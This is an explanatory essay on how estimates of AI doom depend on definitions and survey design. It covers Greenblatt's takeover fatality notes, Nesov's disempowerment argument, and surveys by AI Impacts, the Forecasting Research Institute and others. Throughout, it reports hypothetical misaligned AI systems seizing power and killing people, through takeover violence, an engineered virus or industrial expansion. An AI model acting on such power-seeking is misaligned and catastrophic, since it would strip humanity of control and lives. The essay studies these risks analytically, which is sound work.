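For most listeners, whether an AI takeover counts as doom depends on how many people it kills. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates this in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If misaligned AI systems take over, he thinks extinction is about 25% likely and that about 50% of people would die, on average, across the ways a takeover might go. Half of humanity dying isn't necessarily the most likely result. He defines takeover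 as AI systems seizing effectively all power, rather than getting it from people through deals that the systems mostly honor.

Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The AI systems might kill people to gain or keep power, and failed attempts along the way could also kill many. They might expand their industry until Earth is uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. Or they might actively want to kill people, perhaps because training left them with strange preferences about humans.

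| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| A wish to kill or do something as bad | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average, under the same condition |

The extinction figures add up to about 24%, close to the 25% he reports. He estimates that an average of 35% of people die in the other 75% of takeovers. That adds about 26 points to the 25 from extinction, for a total of roughly 50%.

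Industrial expansion contributes most to the extinction figure. Greenblatt argues that AI systems with all the power and no motive to protect people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of that expansion. But protecting people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even a slight motive might be enough. The AI systems might care a little about people, or somebody else might reward them for keeping people alive. That could be an alien civilization they meet later, or one they never meet but can still bargain with by working out what it would do in return (acausal trade).

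He puts the chance that AI systems have at least a slight motive to save people at 85%. He gives about a 20% chance that this motive would still fail because the systems were impatient, were racing each other or never acted on it. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, or about 70%, for a slight motive that is enough to save most people from industrial expansion. He then raises this a little because some AI systems might care a great deal about people or might not want to expand quickly.

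The estimate depends on unusually broad definitions. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent into someone extremely different, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the change. A takeover that did this to everyone would count as extinction even if everyone were still biologically alive. He also counts scanning someone's mind into a computer as death, unless they consent or would accept it on reflection. Extinction means that everyone is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, but not if people make an informed choice to die out. Someone who counted only biological deaths within a decade could share all his expectations and report a lower figure.

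In the discussion under the notes, Greenblatt later became less optimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to perhaps 35%. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25%, apparently from the same cause. If so, his total for extinction after a takeover would rise to about a third. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty over what counts as extinction.

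### Would AI systems spare anyone?

The 85% for a slight motive has attracted the most criticism. One reader of Redwood Research's copy of the notes accepted the form of the argument but put the chance of AI systems caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader gave about a 1% chance that a genuine concern for humans would carry over from training, reasoning that developers who achieved that would probably have prevented the takeover too. The reader gave trade with aliens 5 to 10%, because the aliens would have to be sad about the loss of humans in particular and not be satisfied with a trillion other happy beings. If those odds replace Greenblatt's in his argument, extinction follows perhaps 85 to 90% of takeovers. Redefining extinction would not reconcile their estimates, because the two disagree about what AI systems would want.

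Another objection was partly about what it means to care slightly. A commenter pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and argued that an AI that cared slightly about people would rather have the galaxy, just as a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference. By slight caring, he meant being willing to spend about a billionth of one's resources on something, however rich one turned out to be. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. After this clarification, the commenter still thought that this sort of caring fits humans well but AI systems badly, and they agreed to disagree.

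Greenblatt now relies more on trade than on kindness. He gives about 35% to AI systems caring enough by themselves. If the AI systems care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome, he gives about 75% to trade providing enough incentive. A critic objected that buyers might want frozen specimens or a pleasant zoo, because the preferences of currently living humans are a tiny fraction of what aliens could value. The critic also wondered whether scanning people without their consent should count as death if they would later approve. Greenblatt was surprised that this mattered so much to the critic's estimate, and said it made little difference to his own. The critic answered that they mainly disagreed about what aliens would want.

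Several readers thought Greenblatt underestimated the killing during the takeover itself. They argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems, and that an engineered virus would remove those threats. Greenblatt answered that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that AI systems might do better by building power slowly than by provoking people with mass murder. The critics replied that coup leaders spare people because they want people to rule over, a motive AI systems would lack.

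### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone

Some readers found a middling death toll implausible. One compared takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. This reader argued that people would fight back if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, and that the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. The reader gave 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, 8% to a toll between 1% and 99%, and 63% to a toll below 1%, and concluded that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation.

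That figure is far above Greenblatt's 50%, but much of the difference may come from what counts as a takeover. The figure follows if takeovers make up exactly the 37 points assigned to futures in which more than 1% of people die, and half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, which gives (29 + 4) / 37 = 89%. This calculation excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 20 of the remaining 63 points, the same forecast would give 33 / 57, or 58%, fairly close to Greenblatt's estimate.

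Someone who thinks either everyone or nobody will die could also expect an average of 50% of people to die, but they would have to put the chance of extinction at 50%, twice Greenblatt's figure. Two people can therefore agree on expected deaths and still disagree about extinction.

### Shlegeris's figure for takeover

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He said that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimate of what would follow, and that takeover was his main reason for expecting massive human fatalities in the next decade. Multiplying his 35% by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover gives about a 9% chance of extinction, though Shlegeris didn't do this calculation himself. The same method gives an expected death toll of about 17% of people.

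The 9% covers takeovers in the next ten years and extinctions up to 300 years after them. A reader had asked Shlegeris for his probability of extinction within ten years, which must be lower, perhaps much lower. In the same discussion, Greenblatt said he expected most of the deaths within a few years of a takeover, but that complete extinction might take considerably longer. The 9% also understates the total probability of extinction from AI, because it leaves out takeovers after the first ten years.

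If doom means extinction, Shlegeris's position is a mild version of the first odd combination, "takeover is likely, but doom is unlikely".

### Nesov's high and low numbers

Nesov's own figures are even further apart. In a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he gave 90 to 95% to permanent disempowerment or extinction, but only 10 to 30% to extinction on the current trajectory. That leaves between 60 and 85% for outcomes in which humanity survives but never regains control of its future. In another comment, he gave a very high probability to losing most of the universe's resources and 20 to 40% to extinction.

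Nesov explains why in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. People mistreat farm animals because doing so is useful to them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to make them suffer. Keeping them alive and comfortable would take almost none of its resources. The argument depends on the AI caring about humanity at least slightly, which Nesov thinks training on human writing might achieve. He compares this to how people probably wouldn't let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no effort. But even a superintelligence has limited resources, so he expects it to keep nearly all of them for itself.

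One commenter thought this balance very fragile, because people would die out if AI systems valued humanity slightly less and would have a real share of power if the systems valued it slightly more. Another, borrowing a comparison from Yudkowsky, said that leaving Earth its sunlight might take as small a share of a superintelligence's resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, but that billionaires don't hand everyone a couple of dollars. Nesov replied that saving humanity is a much more salient cause than giving money to a particular person, and is within a superintelligence's means.

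Nesov's extinction figure can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's. Nesov says that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, which "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity". Greenblatt would count that as extinction if a takeover caused the deaths within 300 years, because he doesn't count humans whom an AI creates afresh. The two could therefore describe the same future and disagree about whether humanity went extinct in it.

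Nesov disagrees with Yudkowsky less than their extinction figures suggest. In *Levels of Doom*, he argues that even if AI systems cared enough to preserve humanity in some form, many of Yudkowsky's arguments would imply that disempowerment is nearly inevitable. Showing only that AI would let people live therefore doesn't answer the case for expecting disempowerment.

### Who gives separate figures

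These forecasters chose to publish more than one number, and people are most likely to do that if they think the outcomes differ in probability. Someone who expects any takeover to kill everyone has little reason to give two figures. We therefore can't infer from these cases how common it is for experts to think takeover is much more likely than extinction. The cases also aren't independent, because Shlegeris relied on Greenblatt's estimate and most of the discussion took place on one forum, LessWrong, where Christiano's figures had been public since 2023. Finding out how many experts hold such views would require asking a broad sample of them about each outcome separately.

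## Surveys that combine extinction and disempowerment

The best-known survey of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, asks about extinction and disempowerment together. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part.

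Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They gave each respondent one of three versions of the question at random. The versions differed in the cause of the disaster or the time allowed for it. Everyone also answered a more general question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

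| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

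The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers in the top row ran from 0% to 70%.

These answers are three years old. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace promised the results of the 2024 round "soon". In November 2026 Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the human benchmark.

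### A narrower outcome with a higher probability

If humanity is destroyed because people could not control an advanced AI, then an AI advance caused the disaster. But someone could also cause extinction with an AI that followed instructions, for example by having it design a virus. The control version of the question therefore covers only some of the futures that the general version covers, so its probability can't be higher. Yet researchers who got the control version gave higher answers, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2% and a median of 10% against 5%.

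No respondent was inconsistent, since nobody saw both versions. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the means, which is about 2.7 times its standard error. The 2022 round also produced the same pattern in a smaller sample, with means of 20.5% and 15.7% and the same two medians. The medians make the effect look larger than it is, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change.

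A likely reason is that naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Different definitions of doom can't account for the gap, because both versions describe the outcome in the same words.

The mean answer was slightly lower for the version with a time limit than for the version without one, as logic requires. Taken literally, the two means imply that researchers place almost nine-tenths of the risk within the next century, though some may have paid little attention to the limit.

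Nearly everyone who answered the general question about machine intelligence also answered one of the three versions about extinction or disempowerment. The average across those three, weighted by the number of respondents, is about 16.6%, but the same people put only 9% on "extremely bad" effects. It is surprising that the 9% is the lower figure, since "extremely bad" seems to include extinction and anything comparable, and respondents had been told to assume that the machines would exist. Respondents had to divide 100% among several outcomes, which may have kept their estimates for the extreme ones low. Some may also have thought that humanity could be permanently disempowered without the result being extremely bad. That would be a difference in definition, but the survey can't separate it from the effect of the format.

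Grace and colleagues found a much larger wording effect when they asked about timing. Researchers on the whole gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others were asked about every *occupation* instead, and they put the 50% point at 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the gap, including that the occupation question came after others about particular jobs, but they don't know which is right. If the way a survey asks its questions can move a date by almost seventy years, it could easily move a probability by three percentage points.

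### How much of the answer is extinction?

All three versions join extinction to disempowerment with an "or", so a single number covers both. A researcher who answered 5% might give 5% to extinction and nothing to disempowerment, or 0.1% to extinction and 4.9% to disempowerment. If respondents were consistent, the median for extinction alone would be between 0% and 5%, but the survey doesn't provide enough information to narrow that range.

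Grace accepts this, and explains in the FAQ that the question goes beyond extinction because her team was interested in anything that effectively ends humanity, even if some people are still alive. She also thinks literal extinction may make up a low share of the answers, because some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about other outcomes. This is weak evidence, since people who write comments may not be typical, and people can worry more about an outcome without thinking it more likely. But Grace has run every round of the survey, and her view goes against the usual reading of its results.

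The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" adds a difficulty because respondents must judge how bad disempowerment would be. Alice and Bob in Nesov's dialogue both expect disempowerment. Alice calls it doom and would presumably answer at least 90%. If Bob thinks it is less severe than extinction, he should leave it out and answer about 5%, his probability that everyone dies. The survey would then record a gap of at least 85 percentage points between two people who make much the same predictions. If Bob thinks it is as severe as extinction, the survey would record almost no gap and would not show that they disagree about whether the outcome is acceptable.

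Later writers have shortened the outcome in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the 14.4% mean an "extinction risk", although it warns in the same passage that definitions of doom vary. Field describes the survey's high estimates as chances of "catastrophic outcomes", and Kauk calls the subject "existential risk". A reader who saw all three descriptions might think they referred to three different surveys.

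Kauk put the general version, word for word, to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, because the models probably learned from published estimates, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Asked to choose the most likely cause of the disaster from a list of four, the models named loss of control in 88% of answers, meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals against people's wishes. Kauk didn't ask which disaster the models were predicting, so their answers don't show whether it would involve people dying.

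Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has a more basic objection to AI Impacts' questions and declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading them. He argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A team at University College London avoided this problem by asking over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the results and answers its title question with "our survey suggests not".

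A researcher could answer both surveys honestly without changing their mind, even though the results appear to contradict each other. Someone may worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, and still put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5%. The open question is better for learning what researchers are thinking about, but it can't supply a probability. Dietterich's suspicion that the 5% is partly a product of being asked has some support. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Grace cites this to show, correctly, that worried respondents did not inflate the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had probably never considered what "disempowerment" should include.

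### Percentages and odds

People's answers also depend on the format they must use. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament's participants as experts and forecasters with good track records. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 members of the public. According to a post that Williams wrote with the institute, they were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US.

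The institute first asked the graduates for percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with their odds, including getting tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X" for each risk. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

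A probability of 2% is 1 in 50, so the estimate for AI shrank by a factor of 600,000, while the estimate for all causes shrank by a factor of 750,000. Both changes are nearly six orders of magnitude.

The graduates estimated the same, almost unambiguous outcome each time, so they were not using a different definition of doom. By comparison, Christiano's highest figure in 2023 was little more than double his lowest, although he was estimating quite different outcomes. If one survey asks for the percentage chance of extinction or disempowerment and another asks for the odds of extinction alone, even an enormous gap between their results may have nothing to do with disempowerment. One can attribute the gap to definitions only if both surveys used the same answer format.

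The cause of the change is unclear because the institute altered two things at once. Asking for a percentage may push people toward numbers between 1 and 99, while listing rare events may push them toward tiny numbers. A survey could separate these effects by giving one group the rare events as percentages and another group everyday events as odds.

It is also unclear whether AI researchers would react in the same way. Grace and colleagues allow that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some extent, though training in quantitative subjects might reduce it. In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to think the effect is small for them:

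- A researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many researchers answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of those were also confused attempts to express a minuscule chance.
- Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas one would expect lower ones if reflection tended to correct an inflated first guess.
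- As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect.

The first two are good reasons to think that researchers who wrote 5% did not have one in a million in mind, but they don't show what the same researchers would have written if asked for odds. The answer format does affect researchers' estimates. When Grace and colleagues gave them fixed years and asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence by each, the 50% point came out 34 years away. When they gave other researchers fixed probabilities and asked for the years, it came out 17 years away. That difference is a factor of two, which is large for a forecast but far smaller than a factor of 600,000.

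### What AI safety leaders count as disempowerment

People who work on AI risk may not agree on what disempowerment means. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

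These figures are much higher than those of the AI researchers, but the two groups answered different questions. The summit's question did not mention AI, so respondents could include a nuclear war or a pandemic. One said that most of their probability came from the effects of technology in general, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. The question also did not require disempowerment to be as severe as extinction. The attendees were a selected group too, since people rarely become leaders in AI safety unless they think the risk is high.

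Several attendees explained how they had understood "disempowerment", and three of their readings are incompatible.

One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. This respondent counted humans as disempowered if they no longer held power, however the new rulers used it.

Another respondent counted a future as disempowerment only if humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. If people deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many of those values, this respondent would not call it disempowerment, even if AI systems made the decisions.

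A third respondent would not count an outcome as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around".

Suppose all three make the same forecast. They give 10% to extinction, 30% to permanent rule by AI systems that do what people would want on reflection, and 10% to permanent rule by AI systems that ignore human values. The first respondent would report 50%, because AI systems hold power in both of the outcomes that people survive. The other two would leave out the 30% and report 20%. This 30-point gap is almost as wide as the range containing the middle half of the real answers, and it comes entirely from how they read one word. The real respondents surely disagree about the future as well, but the published figures don't show how much of the spread comes from that disagreement and how much comes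 from different readings of the word.

The second and third readings can also lead to different answers. In the future Nesov describes, people keep only the solar system, so human preferences would have little influence on most of what happens. The third respondent would probably count that future, but the second might not if enough human values survived in the solar system.

Another attendee asked how much control most people have over their time even today. In this ordinary sense of powerlessness, a person can be disempowered while humanity is not. A permanent dictatorship run by a few humans raises a similar question, since most people would have no power but the rulers would have a great deal. The summit's attendees took this possibility seriously, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing humans from using AI to seize power. The question did not specify whether such a regime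 counts as human disempowerment, so respondents who feared it equally could have given quite different answers.

The Effective Altruism Forum poll that found so little support for counting disempowerment as doom was partly a response to AI Impacts not separating the two outcomes, so its organizer asked about mass loss of life and disempowerment in separate questions. Because most respondents did not count disempowerment as doom, the organizer took the group's median p(doom) to be its median for mass loss of life, 15%. If the summit's attendees use the word in the same way, most of them would object to a headline that called their 25% a p(doom). But the poll had only 21 respondents, all volunteers on one website, which is far too few to establish how anyone else uses the word.

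The poll also asked how high p(doom) would have to be before developing AGI became unacceptable. The median of the handful of answers was 1%. One participant answered 80%, explaining that AI systems in charge might still end poverty and aging, and that most of the doom they had in mind was a mild form of disempowerment. The same participant would presumably tolerate a much lower chance of everyone dying. So both a person's estimate of the risk and the limit they would accept are hard to interpret unless they say which outcome they mean.

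### A changed question at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys that used AI Impacts' description of the outcome but in a different question. Respondents were in the audience at Harvard in March 2026, when Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then discussed it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the median risk estimate rose from about 50% before the event to about 70% after it, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

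Even before the talk, the audience's figures were far above the AI researchers' median of 5%. Much of the gap must come from who attended, since people chose to go to an evening talk about a book with that title. But Kestin and Soares also changed the question in two ways.

The Harvard survey asked respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Their answers are therefore conditional probabilities that exclude the chance of governments stepping in. Someone who gives 50% to disaster without intervention and 10% with it, and who thinks intervention is as likely as not, would answer 50% in the Harvard survey and 30% in the AI Impacts survey. Christiano's two 2023 estimates of the probability of takeover, 22% and 50%, differed for much the same reason.

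They also replaced the blank space for a number with seven ranges. The lowest was "under 5%", which they labelled "very unlikely or impossible", and the middle one was 40 to 60%. Someone who put the chance at 4% and someone who put it at 1 in 30 million would both have ticked the lowest range, and Kestin and Soares would have scored both as 2.5%. People who are unsure may also choose answers near the middle of a scale. AI Impacts' median of 5% lies on the border between the two lowest ranges.

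Kestin and Soares acknowledge these differences and the advances in AI since 2023. Because all of these could affect the answers, comparing the audience with researchers reveals little about any one of them. The audience's answers before and after the event are better evidence, because the same people answered the same question twice. Their answers rose by 6 points on average. The rise was largest among people who had heard little about the subject, of whom 60% raised their answers and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their answers and two lowered them. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to. Spending an hour on the claim that everyone dies could also have changed whether people had extinction or disempowerment in mind, and a question that combines the two would not detect that change.

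### Agreement about an undefined catastrophe

Field's survey of AI experts was even vaguer about the outcome. Field defined AGI for respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, but the paper does not define "catastrophic risks". Field also asked how much respondents agreed with statements about such risks, not how probable the risks were.

While 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. These figures add up to 121%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. They were not necessarily contradicting themselves, since a risk can be exaggerated in public and still deserve attention, as many people believe about plane crashes. Alternatively, they may have thought of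 AI exterminating humanity when they read "overstated" and of something more ordinary when they read "concerned".

Some free-text answers suggest that the experts had different catastrophes in mind. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the idea that it comes from rogue AI rather than from harms that build up slowly, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. This expert's view is close to what Kasirzadeh calls the accumulative hypothesis. Another thought that corporations using AI unethically were a more pressing risk than an evil AI destroying humanity. Both could agree that researchers should worry about catastrophe while rejecting the scenario many readers would associate with that answer. Field published only a selection of the comments, so it is unclear how common such views were.

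Support for caution is just as hard to interpret. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person could want that because they fear extinction, disempowerment, or much smaller harms.

### Asking about each outcome separately

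To find out how much definitions matter, a survey would have to get separate figures for separate outcomes from the same people. Respondents could divide 100% among futures that don't overlap, for example:

- AI causes the death of every human.
- People survive, but AI systems permanently hold effectively all power and most of the future's value is lost.
- People survive under the permanent rule of AI systems, and the future is good.
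- Humans stay in control of AI, but a few of them use it to set up a permanent dictatorship.
- None of these happens.

Anyone could then work out each respondent's probability of extinction, of AI takeover, or of both kinds of bad outcome together. In a final question, respondents could say which of these futures they would call doom. If two people gave different p(doom)s, comparing their figures would show whether they disagreed about what is likely to happen or only about what counts as doom.

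The researchers should test the answer format separately, for example by asking a random half of the sample for percentages and the other half for odds on the same outcomes. They could then attribute differences between the halves to the format and differences among one person's answers to the outcomes. Another group should get AI Impacts' combined question, because people's estimates for disasters listed one by one can add up to more than their estimate for all of them together. Every group would need the same time limit and assumption about government intervention.

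AI Impacts could separate extinction from disempowerment within its existing survey. It already assigns different wordings at random, and respondents already divide 100% among outcomes in its question about high-level machine intelligence. It could split the "extremely bad" category into several parts for some respondents and leave it whole for the others, which would keep the results comparable with earlier rounds. In 2023 it similarly tested two wordings of a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research, giving some people the old wording and others an updated one, and found no significant difference.

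Separate questions would still leave room for interpretation, because the list above depends on what counts as "most of the future's value", and the summit's attendees would not agree about that. Deaths are easier to define. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in mid-2026 the institute asked a panel for separate forecasts of several harms from AI, including events on different scales and large economies becoming authoritarian. Questions of this kind can specify a number of deaths and a date, so that forecasters who disagree are at least disagreeing about the same event.

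## Forecasting studies that fix the definitions

Several times since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked forecasters to estimate AI risk using the same written definitions and deadlines. The forecasters still disagreed widely about extinction, though they came closer on some broader outcomes. This suggests that differing definitions of doom are not the only reason p(doom) figures vary.

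### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute held its tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) Results* lists 169 participants. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and existential risk researchers at think tanks. The superforecasters had outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

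A catastrophe meant at least 10% of the world's population dying within five years. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left, so an event could count as extinction even if a few small groups survived.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the median forecasts for AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives the figures for all causes combined in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

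| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

At one point in the interview, Karger recalls 6% and 1% as the forecasts for extinction from AI, but those are the forecasts for extinction from all causes. The forecasts for AI are 3% and 0.38%.

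The AI experts' median forecast was 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, so two experts with identical beliefs could give figures that differ by a factor of four if they had different events in mind. But when both groups forecast extinction, the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. An expert's 12% for catastrophe is therefore about 32 times a superforecaster's 0.38% for extinction, with a factor of four due to the definition and a factor of about eight due to a difference of opinion.

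Mismatched definitions can also hide a disagreement. A superforecaster who means catastrophe would say about 2%, and an expert who means extinction would say 3%, so they would seem to agree. But the expert thinks each event is several times as likely as the superforecaster does.

Karger warns that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events, and the institute's experiment showed that forecasts can change a lot just because people answer in odds rather than percentages. But both groups in the tournament answered the same questions, so the format doesn't easily explain why one group's answers were so much higher.

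The groups disagreed less about the near future. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI models reached gold-medal standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023 the institute tested both ideas with an eight-week, 22-person adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues published their report in 2024 and a version of it in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025.

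In the tournament, all 11 skeptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The institute expected each of them to put that chance above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group to summarize each other's views and look for the cruxes of their disagreement.

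All participants forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse was unrecoverable if, for at least a million years starting before 2100, the human population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. If all humans chose to become digital, that did not count as a catastrophe. AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022.

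This is much narrower than Ord's definition. It excludes a permanent dystopia with a large population, as well as permanent disempowerment unless the population or the economy also collapses. The team wanted a definition closer to Ord's but could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding when humanity had lost its long-term potential.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2%, while the concerned group's forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55%. The two groups didn't overlap, and people with broadly similar worries still disagreed a great deal.

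The gap between 0.12% and 20% isn't verbal by Chalmers's test, because both groups were forecasting the same described event and could summarize each other's arguments well. However, the institute chose them for their disagreement, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how far experts in general differ.

A few participants changed their forecasts because of the definition. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to an AI takeover in which people survive, perhaps because the AI keeps them alive to trade with distant aliens. The participant now put the chance of such a takeover at 10%. If takeover counts as doom, that participant's p(doom) fell little or not at all.

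One skeptic started at 0.1%, having paid too little attention to the clauses about collapse. The skeptic raised the forecast after realizing that an event before 2100 could count even if it led to extinction only in 2120 or 2220. The skeptic later lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2% after working out that an economy below $1 trillion would mean the deaths of at least 85% of people. These changes were large relative to the starting forecast but tiny compared with the gap of 20 percentage points between the groups.

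### More outcomes and more time

Rosenberg and colleagues report much closer agreement on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. These figures do not by themselves show that the groups had agreed about AI all along and had only been using a narrow definition.

The wider set has six outcomes. Three are extinction, caused deliberately by humans using AI, deliberately by an AI, or accidentally by an AI. In the fourth, AI brings the population below half its 2023 level. In the last two, well-being becomes very low, either because people misuse AI or because AI causes it without human direction. Well-being counts as very low if people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

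The comparison changes both the outcome and the time horizon. Rosenberg and colleagues give separate figures, so a reader can change the outcome first and then the horizon. They also asked about the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Concerned figure divided by skeptics' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 167 |
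| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

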